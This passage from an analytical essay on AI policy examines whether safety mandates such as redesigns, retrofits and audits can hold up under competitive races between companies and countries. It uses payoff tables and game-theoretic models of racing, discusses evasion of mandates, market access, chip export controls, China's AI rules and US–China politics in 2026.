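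A law can also include an equivalence route, which lets a company depart from the usual procedure if it proves that its design is at least as safe. The European rule on alternative means of compliance is a basic version. It would be more useful if officials had to publish their criteria and decide by a deadline, and if they dropped the suggestion that an alternative should also be more efficient.

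Officials would still have to compare very different kinds of evidence, such as a theorem about an agent's objective and a million tests of a chatbot. A lenient official might accept an impressive proof whose assumptions were false. The first applicant would also pay for a precedent that others could use. If it spent $50 million working out what evidence officials would accept and the next company spent only $5 million, both would prefer to go second. Governments could share the first applicant's costs, but they would then have a stake in approving its system.

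Expiry dates would force officials to reconsider tests kept out of habit. The Code already requires companies to reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year. Legislators could apply the same principle to the official rules and end the special treatment of models on sale before July 2025. But an expiry date gives the largest companies another chance to lobby, and they can afford to attend every review. If the government misses the date, it may leave a gap in the law. Frequent changes can also discourage investment in safety, as chemical companies found when the EPA repeatedly changed its rules on safer designs.

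Public funding could sustain alternatives until they can compete. Arthur's model suggests that early support is much cheaper than a later rescue, and Russell wants governments to spend more on assistance games and formal verification. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion over ten years, there is a one in 20 chance that retrofits are inadequate, and there is a one in five chance that the research produces a workable alternative. The programme then has a one in 100 chance of being both needed and successful, so it would be worth its cost if the alternative would save more than $1 trillion in that case.

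Nobody knows those probabilities, and officials may fund the wrong alternative. In the earlier table, the new design deserved help because it would have improved three times as fast as the learned system, but a government deciding at the start could not have known that. Companies might also use the research to improve their learned systems, for example by training language models on assistance games. The public would still benefit, but the money would have strengthened the technology that the alternative was supposed to compete with.

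## Can a mandate hold against rivals it does not bind?

A mandate removes the competitiveness gap only among the companies it covers. A company free to ignore the rule can keep selling a learned system and take customers from the others, whose government will then come under pressure to relax the rule. Testing and reporting duties can survive this pressure because they cost little, but a mandate that forces an expensive redesign probably can't unless the main rival countries adopt it too.

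### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

According to The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

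Suppose companies A and B each choose between a learned system and a working redesign. If both sell learned systems, each earns $15 billion. If only one does, it earns $20 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both redesign, each earns $12 billion, because customers have no alternative. Each learned system on the market also costs each company $4 billion in expected losses, since a serious accident would damage the whole industry. The table shows each company's earnings after these losses, with company A's first.

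| $ billion | B sells the redesign | B sells a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| A sells the redesign | 12, 12 | 1, 16 |
| A sells a learned system | 16, 1 | 7, 7 |

A and B each earn more from a learned system whatever the other does, so both choose one and each ends up with 7 when they could each have had 12.

Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 7 on selling a learned system. If the law covers both companies, each does better with the redesign whatever the other does, and both earn 12. With a penalty of 5, each company would redesign only if it expected the other to, so both might keep selling learned systems.

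| Who faces the penalty of 7 | A sells | B sells | Result for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Learned system | Learned system | 7, 7 |
| Both | Redesign | Redesign | 12, 12 |
| Only A | Redesign | Learned system | 1, 16 |

When B is outside the law, its incentives don't change. The law leaves A 6 worse off and B 9 better off. The world may still be safer, because there is one learned system instead of two, but this benefit disappears if the danger from B's system doubles as it spreads.

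### What models of the race find

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies when a rule improves on what competitors would do by themselves. In its model, two companies race through a series of development steps towards a large prize and earn some revenue at each step. A careful company pays a small cost at each step. A careless one works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

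In a short race, the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. Two careless companies reach the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being careful if s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. However, a careless company that races a careful one takes the whole prize, so care spreads through the industry only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

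If carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, a rule helps because companies choose to be careless even though they would all gain from being careful. Above 78 per cent, they are careful anyway. Below 33 per cent, a rule that slows them down lowers their average payoff. The range in which a rule helps widens with more competitors, since it takes only one careless company to beat the careful ones.

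The finding that regulation does harm at low risk depends on how the model measures welfare. It counts only what the racers receive, so a setback that injured a million bystanders would count as no worse than a bankruptcy. The model is more useful on enforcement. A company caught cutting corners loses its revenue for that step, which is at most 4 in the main example. The prize is 10,000 over 100 steps, or 100 per step, so even certain detection would barely affect the decision to cut corners. Small fines would likewise do little to deter companies that believe they are competing to dominate an industry.

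Han and colleagues gave every company the same chance of detection, so their model has no rival outside the law. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to including one because its companies can face different costs. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

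They find that making computing more expensive for identical companies increases safety only if θ > α/β. Here α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, β measures how quickly performance does, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, a company that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so a tax that makes every company use less computing increases safety. If θ is 0.5, doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, so the tax reduces safety.

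A small subsidy to one company may also backfire and make disaster more likely, while a very large one puts the company so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A national mandate works rather like a subsidy to foreign rivals. If the home company was ahead, the mandate narrows its lead, and when θ is high, closer rivals cut more corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found related behaviour in people, with losing players choosing the unsafe option more often.

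When θ is low, a close race is much less dangerous because both companies can afford to be safe. Research that made safety cheaper would therefore make a national mandate less risky. This is an inference from the model. Jensen and colleagues checked the model by computer for many sets of values but did not prove its general claims. The companies in the model also cannot leave the race or move abroad.

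Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies create a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that makes all three develop much more slowly cuts this to 6 per cent. If only one slows down, its rivals slow a little too, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That is about 27 per cent of the reduction from the common rule.

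In the same model, a lighter duty lowers the risk only to 54 per cent. It requires every company to raise safety's share of its computing from 5 to 25 per cent, and the companies respond by moving more computing into making their systems more capable. Gan chose the starting figures to describe a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the percentages.

Companies may sometimes slow down without a law. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits. They race if the danger is low and slow down if it is high, and at levels in between, either outcome can last. This restraint requires that each company can see and respond to the other's actions.

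### Ways around a mandate

A company might escape a rule on where it may train a model by moving abroad. Moving would help much less against a rule on what it may sell, because the company would still want the same customers. In the payoff table, company A would gain 6 by escaping the penalty, which could pay for many new data centres. It would gain very little by moving to avoid writing a safety plan.

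A government can fine foreign developers' local offices, block payments and forbid businesses to use their products. It will have more trouble stopping individuals from reaching a foreign website, especially if the legal alternative is much less capable.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes the weights, a regulator can act against companies that host the model but cannot recall private copies. Few ordinary customers would run their own model just to avoid an automated check on dangerous commands, but many more might if the law had removed every capable assistant from sale. The people most determined to misuse a model would run their own in either case.

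A company could also comply publicly by selling a preference-uncertain assistant while privately using a learned system for its research. A mandate that applied only at release would then change the product but not the most powerful system. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress also makes mutual restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A law would have to cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does for some duties, and inspectors would need access to the company's computers.

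### Market access

A country with many customers can extend its rules beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. A foreign company that wants to sell in the European Union has to follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere if running two versions of its product would be expensive.

How far this effect goes depends on the cost of the rule. A foreign developer that must either comply everywhere or leave the regulated market will comply if doing so costs less than the profit it earns in that market.

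| Duty | Annual cost to the company | Share of its profit that must come from the regulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and audits | $0.1 billion | 0.7% |
| A retrofit | $1 billion | 7% |
| A redesign | $10 billion | 67% |

Many countries could therefore export a reporting duty, but hardly any could export a requirement to redesign. If the company can sell different versions, a mandate in even a very large market will change only the version sold there. It can easily switch off an automated check for customers elsewhere. Maintaining a new architecture alongside an old one is harder, but a company with $10 billion at stake has a good reason to try.

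### Chips and mutual interest

The United States can also influence foreign developers by restricting exports of advanced chips. In November 2026, it began requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A government could attach safety conditions to such licences, and Russell's proposal for hardware that runs only approved software would go further.

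The November rule instead exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so it depends on who owns the data centre, not on how safe the AI is. Trump also suggested that month that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A government that treats chips as something to trade may not withhold them long enough to force a redesign. Restrictions could still give a mandate more time by slowing foreign rivals.

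Rival states may want the same protection, because a disaster that began in one country could harm the other. Both might therefore accept limits that neither would accept alone. Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause advanced development. Each must be able to detect secret progress and respond in time, and inspections must cost less than the pause is worth to either country.

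Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start but fewer than six after two years. The agreement remains workable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and joint safety research also helps.

Even the longer period may be too short to invent and test a provably beneficial assistant. A treaty requiring the redesign would also be harder to police than a pause. Inspectors can count chips and watch data centres, but they cannot yet confirm that a large network is uncertain about what people want. Countries could more easily agree to test whether models can break into computer systems or copy themselves, since both sides could repeat the tests.

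### The China argument

Opponents of strict rules often argue that China would take the lead if American companies had to slow down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this argument leads governments that say they support responsible AI to delay or weaken firm limits. But the worry is reasonable. In Gan's scenario, a rival six months behind would catch a completely halted leader in a year. It would take longer than six months because the rival could no longer learn from the leader's progress.

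A domestic rule might increase global risk. Gan finds that a monthly cap on risk lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. This result depends on assumptions about both countries that nobody can yet test.

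Russell replies that China already regulates AI strictly. Bove also lists China and the European Union among the powers that have regulated AI more strictly than the United States. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, partly support this claim. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Their systems must also uphold "core socialist values". No American federal law imposes a comparable duty on chatbots in general.

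However, much of the Chinese regime concerns content, including political content, discrimination and the misuse of personal data. Technical guidance from 2024 tells companies to test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and requires acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Passing such a test is the weakest grade of evidence described earlier, and it falls far short of a proof that a system will stay under control.

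The interim measures also exempt research and internal systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it privately, or offer it only to customers abroad, without being covered by these rules, although other Chinese laws might apply.

Russell's reply rebuts the claim that any requirement before release would let an unregulated rival win the race. Chinese companies already meet such requirements, and American companies could too. But the reply doesn't answer the objection to a $10 billion redesign, because China requires nothing comparable of its own companies.

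### The politics of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Two days later, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also said the claim that AI would take over was a "hoax".

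One answer to his question, suggested by the payoff table, is that a company may want a rule that binds everyone even though it would lose by following that rule alone. A less flattering explanation, which Fudenberg and Koh attribute to critics, is that intervention could protect established companies from competition. Both could be true. Either way, the executives were asking for a slower pace, which would give researchers more time to work on redesigns but would not require anyone to adopt one.

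The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This fight directly affects the lighter duties in state laws, but it matters to a redesign mandate mainly as a precedent, since a state that passed one would face the same challenge with far more money at stake.

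The US and China have made only light commitments on AI. In September, the two governments created a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

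At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed any global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Shared tests and an incident channel could make both countries' lighter duties more effective and build some of the trust that inspections would need, but they give no company a reason to change its architecture.

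A redesign mandate also has to stay in force longer than a lighter duty. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a new government repeals the law or gives in to foreign competition. A company that needs one year to add a retrofit has a 90 per cent chance of finding the law still in force when it finishes. If a redesign takes six years, that chance falls to 53 per cent, and a company that expects repeal may reasonably decide not to start.
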